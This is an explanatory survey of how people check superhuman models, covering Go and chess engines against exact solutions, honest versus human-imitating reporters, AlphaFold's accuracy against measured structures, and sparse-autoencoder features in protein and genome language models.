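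*Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) shows a position in which White has a certain win, but KataGo gives White only a 30% to 34% chance of winning, even when it searches up to 200,000 visits. KataGo and the solver also played each other from 120 easier positions that White should win. Playing White, the solver won all 120 and KataGo won 109.

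KataGo was probably off by only about a point in these positions. An error that small rarely matters in a normal game, but here it decides who wins.

### Agreement, results and exact solutions

A researcher can check a move or an evaluation against a strong engine, the results it leads to in play, or an exact solution.

Agreement with an engine is the easiest standard to measure, since an engine can evaluate any position, but the standard changes when the engine changes. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that KataGo's analysis of 9x9 openings has mostly stayed the same since 2024, but its evaluations of some variations have changed a lot. A move that the engine marked as an error in 2024 may turn out to have been right.

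Game results are independent of the engine's own evaluations, but they depend on the opponent. Anyone who had tested KataGo only against professionals would have concluded that it judged rings of stones correctly, because professionals didn't know to attack them.

An exact solution depends on neither the engine nor the opponent, but it exists for only a tiny part of either game.

When the correct evaluation of a position is unknown, researchers can still look for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested the chess engines Leela and Stockfish on pairs of positions that should have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image with the colors swapped. If an engine evaluates the two differently, at least one evaluation is wrong. This method can't detect an error that the engine makes in both positions. For example, the Go engine KataGo could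 misjudge a ring of stones and also misjudge its mirror image, which is still a ring.

### Honest reports of mistaken beliefs

Suppose somebody trains a reporter to answer questions about KataGo's evaluation of a game, then asks it whether a ring of stones that is about to be captured is safe. KataGo's network treats the ring as safe, so a direct translator would answer yes, which matches the network's evaluation but is wrong. If the labelers know Pelrine's attack, a human simulator would correctly answer no, but that answer would come from the labelers' knowledge rather than from KataGo's.

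A test that scored only accuracy would give the human simulator the higher score here. The reporter therefore needs separate scores for honesty (matching what the engine has computed) and accuracy (matching the truth). A perfectly honest reporter is as accurate as its engine. If it reported the moves of Leela's strong network without search, it would be wrong in 0.23% of the positions that Haque and colleagues tested. A reporter that made fewer mistakes than that must be getting some answers from a source other than the engine.

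When the engine and the labelers disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. In most positions it will be the engine, so the honest answer is also the accurate one. The rings are an exception, so they can show whether a reporter follows the engine even when the engine is wrong.

To score an engine's honesty, though, an evaluator has to know what the engine believes, and its parts can favor different moves. In one endgame that Haque and colleagues tested, Leela's policy network rated a queen move that only drew slightly above the winning move, but its value network rated the position after the winning move much higher. A short search then chose the winning move. The evaluator has to decide in advance which of these three outputs counts as Leela's belief.

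The information may also be present in the network without affecting its estimate, as in the puzzles where a winning move appeared in Leela's middle layers but was not its final choice. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations for a ring and for a nearly identical position in which one changed stone broke the ring. A few groups of activations in one layer differed strongly, and the later training against rings changed those same groups. KataGo's activations therefore differ when the ring is broken, but nobody has shown that any part of the network correctly encodes whether the ring is safe.

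KataGo's value network learned to predict the results of games KataGo played against itself. If a copy of KataGo would never attack the ring, an estimate of 99% may be a good prediction of how a game against that copy would end, even though the position is lost against a player who knows what to do. A reporter could truthfully answer both that KataGo would beat the copy and that the ring is doomed, so the evaluator also has to specify which of the two the question is about.

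## AlphaFold and the checking of predicted protein structures

AlphaFold, a series of programs from DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person can. Biologists can measure these shapes, so researchers can compare AlphaFold's predictions with measurements of proteins it never trained on. This makes the predictions easier to check than a chess or Go engine's judgment of a position, which nobody can confirm for certain outside a few solved endings.

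### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional structure. This structure largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can quickly read a protein's sequence, the order of its residues, but measuring its structure takes months to years. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) counted about 100,000 unique proteins with known structures, compared with billions of known sequences. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) reported that decades of experiments had determined the structure of 17% of the residues in human proteins.

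A protein usually settles into the arrangement with the lowest free energy, so its sequence is in principle enough to determine its shape. But nobody can work out the shape just by looking at the sequence. Two residues that touch in the folded protein may be hundreds of places apart in the chain, and each residue's position depends on all the others. Even with a perfect formula for the energy, one would have to search an enormous number of possible shapes. An expert can often infer the shape from the measured shape of a related protein, but has little evidence to use without one.

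### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, gets much of its information from evolution. It searches databases for related sequences, such as versions of the protein in other species, and lines them up so that corresponding residues share a column. If two residues touch, a mutation in one can make a compensating mutation in the other advantageous, so their columns tend to change together. Biologists were already using this pattern to infer which residues touch before AlphaFold existed.

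The network keeps two tables. The first holds the aligned sequences. The second, called the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues, or about 147,000 entries for a protein of 384 residues. Each of the network's 48 main blocks uses alignment columns that change together to update the pair entries, and uses the pair entries to update the sequence table. The network also uses the entries for two sides of a triangle of residues to adjust the entry for the third, because in any real shape the lengths of two sides limit the length of the third (dᵢₖ ≤ dᵢⱼ + dⱼₖ).

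A structure module then converts the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them in several rounds. It lets the chain break temporarily so that it can correct different regions at once. The program then feeds the result back into the network and repeats the process.

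AlphaFold 2 learned from measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. For each training protein, the program aligned the predicted structure with the measured one at each residue in turn, and each time penalized the distances between the predicted and measured positions of the atoms. DeepMind then used the trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the more confident predictions, and trained a new network on these together with the measured structures.

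AlphaFold also gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. It estimates how well the distances between nearby atoms would match those in a measured structure. Jumper and colleagues checked this on 10,795 protein chains whose structures came out after the training data ended. The best straight-line fit was

actual score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17,

so a chain with a confidence of 90 would typically score about 88.6. The correlation was 0.76, which leaves room for large errors on individual chains.

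The part of the network that produces pLDDT is a very limited reporter, since it only estimates how accurate the prediction is. It learned from measurements, so it had no labeler's opinion to imitate. But it trained only on proteins whose structures researchers had managed to measure, and people also use it for proteins whose structures are unmeasured.

### Blind tests

Since 1994, teams have competed every two years to predict protein structures in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The organizers ask laboratories for the sequences of proteins whose structures the laboratories are about to make public. Teams submit their predictions before the structures are public, so they can't train on the answers. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures.

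In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, and the next best method had 2.8. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) To calculate the error for one protein, assessors lay the prediction over the measured structure and compute

√((1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖²),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the predicted and measured positions of residue i's central carbon atom. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein, so a prediction can score well with one short stretch completely wrong.

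The 2022 round brought a similar jump for complexes, in which several proteins fit together. Progress then slowed, and CASP (2026), the organizers' page for the latest round, describes the 2024 results as a sign of a plateau. For single proteins, the overall fold left little room for improvement, and the *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that predictors missed none of the target folds in 2024. Complexes were much harder. The *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the targets were very difficult, especially antibodies bound to antigens, and that each group got only about a quarter of these right.

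For 2026 the organizers therefore chose categories in which deep learning had done poorly, including antibody complexes, drug-like molecules bound to proteins, RNA, and proteins with more than one shape. They presented the results in Rome at the end of November. 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among their structures. The rankings don't show how closely the winning predictions matched the measurements, so it's unclear from them how much antibody predictions have improved.

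### Predictions against crystal data

Most of the measured structures that AlphaFold learned from come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers scatter X-rays off a crystal of the protein, calculate a map of where the electrons are, and fit a model of the atoms into the map. The model they deposit in the archive is an interpretation of the map, and some biologists suggested that AlphaFold might be right where it disagrees with that model.

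Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested this against 102 maps calculated without using the deposited models. The method started from AlphaFold's predictions, so if anything it favored them. Even so, the deposited models had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. Many predictions were slightly bent overall, and correcting for this raised the predictions' correlation to 0.67. So when the two disagreed, the deposited model was usually better.

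The researchers also compared AlphaFold's confidence in each residue with that residue's error. As a baseline, they used pairs of measurements of the same protein in two different crystal forms. The measurements in each pair differ a little because proteins are flexible.

| AlphaFold's confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 ångströms | 10% |
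| 80 to 90 | 1.1 ångströms | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 ångströms | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 ångströms | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystal forms | 0.3 ångströms | 5% |

The confidence scores are informative, since errors grow steadily as confidence falls. But one in ten residues in the highest-confidence group was badly misplaced, twice the rate found between two crystals of the same protein. In one protein, a stretch of six high-confidence residues ran through a region where the map showed no chain.

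Terwilliger and colleagues separately examined the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone and do much of a protein's chemistry. Of the side chains AlphaFold predicted with moderate to high confidence, 20% differed substantially from the deposited model, and 7% clearly contradicted the map. The rate of clear contradictions was also 7% among residues that the original publications had singled out for discussion, so errors occur even in the parts biologists care about most.

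An expert couldn't have found these errors by checking whether the structures looked normal. The predictions scored slightly better than the deposited models on standard checks of backbone and side-chain geometry. Only 0.2% of their side chains had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5% in the deposited models. A labeler who judged structures by how natural they looked would have preferred the less accurate ones, much as the SmartVault's owner would prefer the footage with the fake diamond.

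Some of the disagreement arises because AlphaFold 2 lacks information about factors such as bound molecules, which can change a protein's shape.

### Predictions that helped to solve structures

A good prediction can speed up the experiment that checks it. An X-ray detector records the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase, which crystallographers need to calculate the electron density map. They can estimate the phases from a model that is close enough to the real structure. Before AlphaFold, they usually needed a measured structure of a related protein for this.

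*AlphaFold two years on* describes many cases in which a prediction served this purpose, including some where every candidate from the archive had failed and one where the protein had a fold nobody had seen before. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes software that automates the process by alternating between predicting the structure and fitting it to the X-ray data. Terwilliger and colleagues had already run this kind of procedure on 215 recent structures that had originally required extra measurements to recover the phases. It produced good models for 102 of them without those measurements.

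This is stronger evidence than a visual resemblance between two structures, because phases from a badly wrong model normally give a map that makes no sense, while phases from a good model reveal details the model lacked.

Chemists have also tested predicted structures by using them to search for molecules that bind to a protein. In trials cited by *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, AlphaFold 2's structures led to about as many new binding molecules as measured structures did, and the molecules were about as good. A prediction can evidently help with this search even if some of its details are wrong.

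### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins have more than one stable shape. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) cites work on lymphotactin, which switches between two unrelated folds. AlphaFold was trained to predict the structure most likely to appear in the archive, so it may miss a protein's second shape.

Feldman and Skolnick (2026), in *AlphaInterp*, tested AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, on 46 pairs of proteins with similar sequences that fold differently in one region. AlphaFold 3 predicted nearly the same shape for that region in both members of a pair, with an average difference of 2 ångströms, but its predictions were about 7 ångströms from the measured structures. Its average confidence was 77 in these regions and 82 elsewhere, a difference that suggested a problem but would hardly have alarmed a user.

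Wayment-Steele and colleagues had some success predicting alternative folds with AlphaFold 2 by sorting a protein's related sequences into clusters and making a prediction from each. The network can therefore produce more than one fold for at least some proteins, depending on which related sequences it is given.

### Altered binding sites

AlphaFold 3 and similar programs also predict where a small molecule, or ligand, sits on a protein. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of the right position without being told where to look, compared with 38% for the previous best program. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) asked whether such results depend on the physical forces that hold a ligand in place.

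Masters and colleagues used CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged residues help to hold it. The researchers made three altered versions of CDK2 by replacing all 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP. In the first they used glycine, which has almost no side chain, in the second phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket, and in the third residues as unlike the originals as possible. They gave the altered proteins to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

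All four programs still placed ATP in its original site after the change to glycine. With phenylalanine, two kept it entirely in the pocket and the other two still placed it close by, and some predicted structures had overlapping atoms. After the third change, the programs again placed ATP in the original site. In a wider test of AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes, more than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed in place after each kind of change.

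Nobody measured the altered proteins, so Masters and colleagues used physical simulations to estimate how often the ligand would stay bound. For CDK2, the estimates were 61% with the original residues, 42% with glycine and 0% with either of the other changes. ATP could plausibly still bind to the glycine version, so that result is weak evidence against the programs, while the other two are much stronger evidence.

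The programs did respond to some changes. As the researchers added methyl groups to a sugar, which should stop it from binding, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of its binding pocket, while Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group.

Masters and colleagues think the related sequences partly cause this error. A database search for the altered protein probably returns the same relatives as before, all of which suggest a working binding site. The training data may also contribute. The archive's structures show ligands that did bind, so a program trained on them has had few examples of ligands that can't. The program may be predicting where the ligand would sit if it bound, when the user wants to know whether it binds at all.

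### A learned energy function or recalled patterns

Biologists disagree about what AlphaFold has learned. It may have learned something like the physics that makes one shape more stable than another, or it may use related sequences to recognize a kind of fold from its training data and then fill in the details.

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argue that AlphaFold 2 has learned an energy function, meaning a score that is best near the protein's true shape but need not equal its physical free energy. In their account, AlphaFold 2 uses the sequences of related proteins to find roughly the right region among all possible shapes, then improves the structure by following this score.

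To test this, they took away the related sequences and gave AlphaFold candidate shapes instead. For each of 133 proteins, they had thousands of candidates of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold the protein's sequence and one candidate at a time, with the candidate's own residues blanked out so that they couldn't reveal the answer. They scored each candidate by multiplying AlphaFold's two confidence measures by the similarity between the candidate and the structure AlphaFold returned.

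The resulting ranking had an average correlation of 0.925 with the candidates' true quality, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta, whose energy function people designed by hand, and 0.831 for a neural network built for the task. But without candidates or related sequences, AlphaFold couldn't predict these proteins' structures. Its average TM-score was 0.408, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 roughly marks the same overall fold.

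Many of these proteins may have been in AlphaFold's training data, so it could have memorized their shapes. Roney and Ovchinnikov therefore repeated the test on proteins from the 2020 CASP round, whose structures were not public when the training data ended. AlphaFold again ranked candidates better than every method entered in that round's contest for judging structures. It could not have memorized those particular structures, though its training data could still have included similar ones.

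Feldman and Skolnick favor the other account. AlphaFold 3's average TM-score fell from 0.94 to 0.54 when they removed the related sequences for 400 proteins published after its training data ended. Accuracy stayed high until they had removed more than 99% of the relatives, which left about 47 per protein. In a smaller test, ten relatives chosen at random worked almost as well as the full set. Ten near-copies of the protein hardly helped, and sequences from unrelated proteins didn't help at all. They conclude that AlphaFold 3 works much like an advanced system for recognizing folds. The result for near-copies suggests that it recognizes folds by which residues have varied during evolution, since near-copies contain little of that information.

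But the drop to 0.54 fits both accounts. Roney and Ovchinnikov also expect AlphaFold to fail without related sequences, because it would have no good place to start its search.

Mutations are a better test, because a program that had learned the energetics should respond when they ruin a protein's core. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, replaced residues in 200 proteins with deliberately disruptive ones. With 40% of the residues replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the original fold for single-chain proteins on average. With 20% replaced, its average confidence was 0.62, just above the usual threshold of 0.6 for trusting a prediction. ESMFold, which uses a protein language model instead of aligned sequences from related proteins, changed its predictions after far fewer replacements. The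 researchers didn't make the mutated proteins, so they don't know which of the changed predictions were right, but few biologists would expect most of these proteins to keep their shape.

This is good evidence that AlphaFold 3, as people normally use it, is not sensitive enough to its input sequence. The network may still have an energy function that is outweighed by information from related sequences. Researchers could test this by combining the two experiments. They would give AlphaFold the original shape as a candidate, remove the related sequences, and see whether its score falls as they introduce disruptive mutations. If the score tracks the measured loss of stability, the network has learned something close to the energetics.

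Each account may describe part of the process. On current evidence, related sequences mostly determine which fold AlphaFold predicts, but the network can also assess fairly well whether a sequence suits a given shape. General-purpose AI agents also depend on databases. Zheng (2026) reports in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that they predict structures reasonably well with access to known sequences and structures, and much worse without it.

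### An answer without an explanation

AlphaFold's output is a list of coordinates for the atoms in a protein. If the coordinates are correct, people learn the protein's shape but not why the chain folds that way. To explain the folding, they would need to know which contacts hold the shape together, what would happen if one of them changed, and how the chain reaches that shape from its unfolded state.

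The intermediate structures inside AlphaFold's network are stages in a calculation, and a real protein chain need not pass through them as it folds. Jumper and colleagues converted the contents of each block of the network into a structure and obtained 192 successive versions for each protein. For one bacterial protein, the network found the final shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a coronavirus protein, it rearranged the pieces through nearly the whole network. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, whose work Masters and colleagues cite, concluded that structure predictors were not learning the physics of folding.

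Go players compensate for KataGo's lack of explanations by trying changes to a position, but this method can mislead with AlphaFold. A biologist who replaces an important residue and gets the same predicted structure might conclude that the residue doesn't matter, when AlphaFold has just based its prediction on related proteins.

People also can't easily absorb AlphaFold's skill. Studying AlphaZero's moves may help a grandmaster play better, but a biologist who has studied a thousand predicted structures still can't look at a new sequence and tell how it will fold. People mostly get a large number of separate facts from AlphaFold. Finding out whether the network also contains general principles that people could learn would mean examining its internal features. Researchers have studied such features more closely in protein language models.

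### The cost of a check

AlphaFold 2 takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a 384-residue protein, plus the time to search the databases. Measuring a structure can take months or years. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* holds over 260 million predictions, about 2,600 for every unique protein whose structure was known in 2021, so laboratories will never measure more than a small fraction of them.

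A chess player who doubts a move can check it with another engine in seconds, or get an exact answer from a tablebase if few enough pieces are left. Someone testing whether a chess reporter is honest could therefore check thousands of its answers in an afternoon and use the results to train it further. With proteins, each new round of checking could take years.

Measuring a protein's structure is slow, but it provides better evidence than checking one chess engine against another in a middlegame. The second engine may share the first one's mistake, whereas a crystal doesn't depend on any predictor, and a single measurement checks hundreds of residues. Researchers can avoid most of the wait by using structures that laboratories are already measuring, as CASP does, but they are then limited to the proteins those laboratories have chosen, which tend to be the ones that can be measured.

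## Unnamed features in protein and genome models

A protein language model is a neural network trained only on protein sequences, without measured structures or descriptions of what the proteins do. Its activations still contain a good deal of information about protein structure and function. Researchers read this information with sparse autoencoders, which find patterns in the activations without a list of concepts to look for. Many of these patterns match nothing in the biological databases, which makes them a good place to look for unknown biology. So far, most of the findings they have led to were already documented or have not yet been tested.

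### Learning from sequences alone

ESM-2 is the most studied of these models. During its training, a program hides about 15% of the amino acids in a protein, and the model gives a probability to each possible amino acid at each hidden position (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026, *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*). Training reduces the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct amino acid. Predicting well takes some knowledge of proteins. For instance, the residues that carry out the reaction are nearly always the same within a family of enzymes, so recognizing the family helps the model predict them.

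Evo 2, a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, learned from DNA by predicting each base (A, C, G or T) from the ones before it. It can take in up to a million bases at once, according to *Interpreting Evo 2* by Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally.

Protein and genome models learn from sequences produced by evolution, not from human labels, but they may still learn something less interesting than physics. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites evidence that protein language models mostly store which residues vary together, much the same information that AlphaFold gets from related sequences.

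### How a sparse autoencoder works

The smallest version of ESM-2 has six layers, each of which produces 320 activations per residue. Few of these activations have an obvious meaning on their own. The usual explanation is that the network represents each concept as a combination of activations, which lets it represent more concepts than it has activations.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate these combinations. It takes the activations x, computes a much longer list of feature values f, and rebuilds the activations from them:

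f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each dᵢ is a direction in the activations, like the concept vectors that Schut and colleagues looked for in AlphaZero, and fᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to reduce

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term makes the rebuilt activations accurate. The second, as in McGrath's probes, pushes most of the values to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. A version called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the k largest values.

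Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that few features should be active at a time because a large dataset involves many concepts but any one item involves only a few. But the loss doesn't refer to biology or guarantee that a feature has a single meaning. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProtSAE* that features from protein models often mix several concepts, so they tie some of the features to labeled concepts during training. This makes those features easier to interpret, but it also means that they can't be discoveries.

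### Matching features to a database

Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of the small ESM-2, with 10,240 features per layer. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. The concepts included binding sites, structural motifs and whole domains, which are sections of a protein that fold as a unit.

They scored each pair of a feature and a concept by

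F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Precision, P, is the share of the feature's active residues that carry the annotation. Recall, R, is the share of annotated regions in which the feature is active at least once. Recall is counted by region rather than by residue because one feature was active at only two positions in a domain hundreds of residues long. Its recall by residue was 0.011, although it was active in every instance of the domain.

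A match required an F1 above 0.5 in two separate sets of proteins. This threshold is fairly lenient, since a feature that is active in every annotated region can reach 0.5 even if two thirds of the residues where it is active lie outside those regions. Even so, no layer had more than 2,548 matching features. (A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309.) At least three quarters of the features in every layer therefore had no match.

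At most 46 of the 320 original activations in a layer (14%) matched a concept, compared with 25% of the features, so the features are not as much easier to name as the raw counts suggest. But the features matched many more different concepts, up to 143 compared with 15.

As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and repeated the whole procedure. The features from the shuffled network matched none of the biological concepts, but hundreds matched single amino acids. A sparse autoencoder can evidently find patterns that come from the input rather than from what the model has learned.

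The researchers also tested whether ESM-2 uses some of its features. In collagen-like proteins, every third residue is a glycine, and three features respond to this pattern. When the researchers increased the activation of those features at one glycine, the model gave a higher probability to another glycine three places later, where they had changed nothing.

### What the unmatched features might be

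Some features may match no database entry because the databases are incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that a main database of short protein motifs held only about 350 in 2025, because finding one by experiment takes a lot of work.

Setlur and colleagues tried more kinds of label. They trained their own autoencoders on the small ESM-2 and checked whether each feature's activity was related to database annotations, short sequence motifs, position in the chain, or the local shape of the protein's backbone. The table gives the percentage of features with a statistically significant relation.

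| Layer | Database annotation | Sequence motif | Position | Local shape | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.0 | 69.3 | 62.2 | 84.4 | 86.5 |
| 4 | 61.5 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 92.8 | 93.5 |
| 6 | 67.7 | 77.2 | 71.4 | 94.5 | 94.6 |

This standard leaves hardly any feature unlabeled, but it is a low standard. A feature is typically active on about 1% of a protein's residues, and a label passes if it predicts those residues even slightly better than chance. The label "local shape" means only that a classifier could partly predict the feature from 44 measurements, including curvature, contacts and amino acid content. Most biologists would still be unable to say what such a feature represents.

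The more useful result is that features with the same database label often respond to different shapes. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes similar distinctions. It reports several features for the alpha helix, a common coil in proteins, rather than a single one. For example, one responds to the start of a helix and another to helices buried inside the protein. A biologist would understand these at once, but no curator has had a reason to annotate them. Many unmatched features are probably finer versions of ideas that people already have.

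### Findings from protein features

Simon and Zou looked for proteins in which a feature was strongly active but the annotation it usually matched was missing. One feature responds to the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. It was highly active in a protein that had no Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot, and a second database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein contains the motif. Another feature led to a missing domain label, which InterPro also confirmed. Biologists already had this information in InterPro, so these were gaps in Swiss-Prot's records rather than in human knowledge.

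A group of features without a Swiss-Prot match came closer to new knowledge. Claude, Anthropic's language model, described one as responding to bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. In one such enzyme, the residues where the feature was active lay next to annotated binding sites for a sugar compound and for magnesium. Simon and Zou proposed binding sites at the corresponding places in enzymes that lacked these annotations. They say these proposals still need validation.

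Adams and colleagues used a different method on a larger version of ESM-2. They fitted linear probes to predict a property of a protein from its feature values, then examined the features with the largest weights. The probe that predicted which proteins end up in the cell's nucleus relied on features for nuclear localization signals, short sequences that direct proteins there. Adams and colleagues argue that if nobody had known about these signals, the probe would have provided a strong hypothesis. Their argument is fair, and rediscovering known biology is a sensible first test of the method, but the right feature is easier to recognize when one already knows the answer.

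When the answer was not already known, Adams and colleagues could not say what the probe had found. One feature that predicts whether a protein sits in a membrane responds mainly to runs of the amino acid alanine, and nobody knows why. It might reflect an undiscovered mechanism, a bias in the training data, or a flaw in ESM-2 or the autoencoder. Only an experiment could settle this, and the researchers name such experiments as the next step.

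*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a 2026 study of small antibody fragments called nanobodies, reports features that track heat stability. Some correspond to known causes, such as bonds between cysteines. Others point to residues that nobody had linked with stability, and these are so far only candidate causes.

Laboratory data support some of the named features. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* used experiments in which biologists had made many mutations in a protein and measured how well each version worked. A mutation did more damage when it silenced a named feature, such as one for a binding site, at more positions. The researchers hadn't used these measurements to find the features, so the result is good evidence that the named features track function, but it doesn't test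 the unnamed ones.

### Viral DNA in Evo 2

Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 26 of Evo 2 because that layer seemed to have the most interesting biological features. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports features for the boundaries between coding and noncoding parts of genes, for sites where regulatory proteins bind, and for elements of protein structure. The researchers found many of these by searching for features that were more active where a known concept occurred. Like the probes that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero, this search can only find concepts that people already have.

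One of Evo 2's features responds to prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It also responds to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a defense against later infections, and still does when researchers scramble those pieces. The Evo 2 team concluded that the model has learned to associate the stored pieces with viruses rather than simply memorizing viral sequences. But a scrambled piece is no longer viral DNA, so "prophage" isn't quite the right name for what the feature detects.

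*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on other, held-out genomes. In some it was active almost exactly where the prophages were, and in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. The feature's average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. So a feature's name may be convincing in one genome but inaccurate in another.

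### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

The best example of a finding first made by examining a biological model's internals concerns Alzheimer's disease. Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente, was trained on human DNA sequences and the chemical marks on them, called methylation. Some of this data came from DNA fragments that circulate in blood. Prima Mente trained a classifier on Pleiades's activations to detect Alzheimer's, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an investigation of what the classifier relied on.

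A sparse autoencoder on Pleiades's last layer traced most of the classifier's performance to nine features, all of which closely followed fragment length. This was unexpected because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's with methylation. Cancer researchers already study fragment length, but nobody had applied it systematically to Alzheimer's.

Goodfire then tested the idea without the neural network by building a simple classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length in particular regions of the genome, chosen from 2,478 candidates. The classifier scored an AUC of 0.78 on 25 people from a different study (guessing gives 0.5). Similar classifiers based on methylation and on the cell types the fragments came from scored 0.55 and 0.54. One that combined all three kinds of measurement scored 0.84 but was no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease, so it probably doesn't respond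 to brain disease in general.

The finding was checked on a held-out group of only 25 patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation. These intervals overlap too much to establish which is the better signal. Goodfire also warns that fragment length may reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease itself. Finding out would take experiments. Tests on larger groups are under way.

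Fragment length is easy to check because it is a familiar quantity that any laboratory can measure. The researchers arrived at it through the nine features, and only its connection with Alzheimer's was new. A feature that represents a concept people don't have would be much harder to turn into a simple classifier.

### Descriptions written by language models

Experts can't examine tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers have given the job to language models. For each of 1,200 features, Simon and Zou showed Claude a set of proteins, the proteins' database entries, and how strongly the feature responded to each protein. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used it to predict the feature's response to other proteins. The median correlation between the predicted and actual responses was 0.72, and the results were similar whether or not the feature matched a Swiss-Prot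 concept.

A description can pass this test without being right. If a feature responded to an unknown motif that occurs only in one family of bacterial enzymes, the description "active in this family" would predict its responses very well without mentioning the motif.

In May 2026, the research organization Biohub released ESMC, a protein language model with 6 billion parameters. Candido and colleagues, who developed the model, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on one of its layers, allowing 64 features to be active at each residue. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 then wrote a description of every feature. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the features fall into 14 categories, including structural motifs (3,096 features), binding sites for small molecules (2,984) and catalytic functions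 (1,189). The 11 categories named in the paper contain 16,113 features, leaving 271, or less than 2%, for the other three.

Almost every ESMC feature has a familiar kind of name, while at least three quarters of those in the small ESM-2 matched none of 433 fixed concepts. Some of this difference may be real, because ESMC is hundreds of times larger and free-text descriptions can cover far more than a fixed list. But a language model asked for a description will nearly always write one. It was trained on what people have written about proteins, so it is likely to give an unfamiliar pattern the name of the nearest familiar one.

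The instructions given to a labeling model can push it further toward known patterns. In *SAE-RNA*, Kim and Nam (2026) had GPT-5 label features from a model of RNA and gave it a list of known RNA motifs to refer to. All 15 example labels they print name a run or an excess of certain bases, usually with the kind of structure where it occurs. These labels may be accurate, but a program that counts bases could have found most of the same patterns. Kim and Nam call their method exploratory, not a validated means of discovery.

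Hu and colleagues used ESMC's features to sort microbial enzymes into 161 classes. Given only the list of active features, a simple classifier got 78.9% of held-out enzymes right, close to the 80.5% from biologists' usual method of looking up the most similar known protein. The features therefore carry information about function. This result doesn't support the descriptions of the features, because the classifier never used them. The study also lists 169,859 groups of little-known proteins that may be enzymes, but Hu and colleagues found these by searching existing domain annotations for keywords, not by looking at the features. Biohub (2026) also reports laboratory experiments, though these were on new proteins designed with its models.

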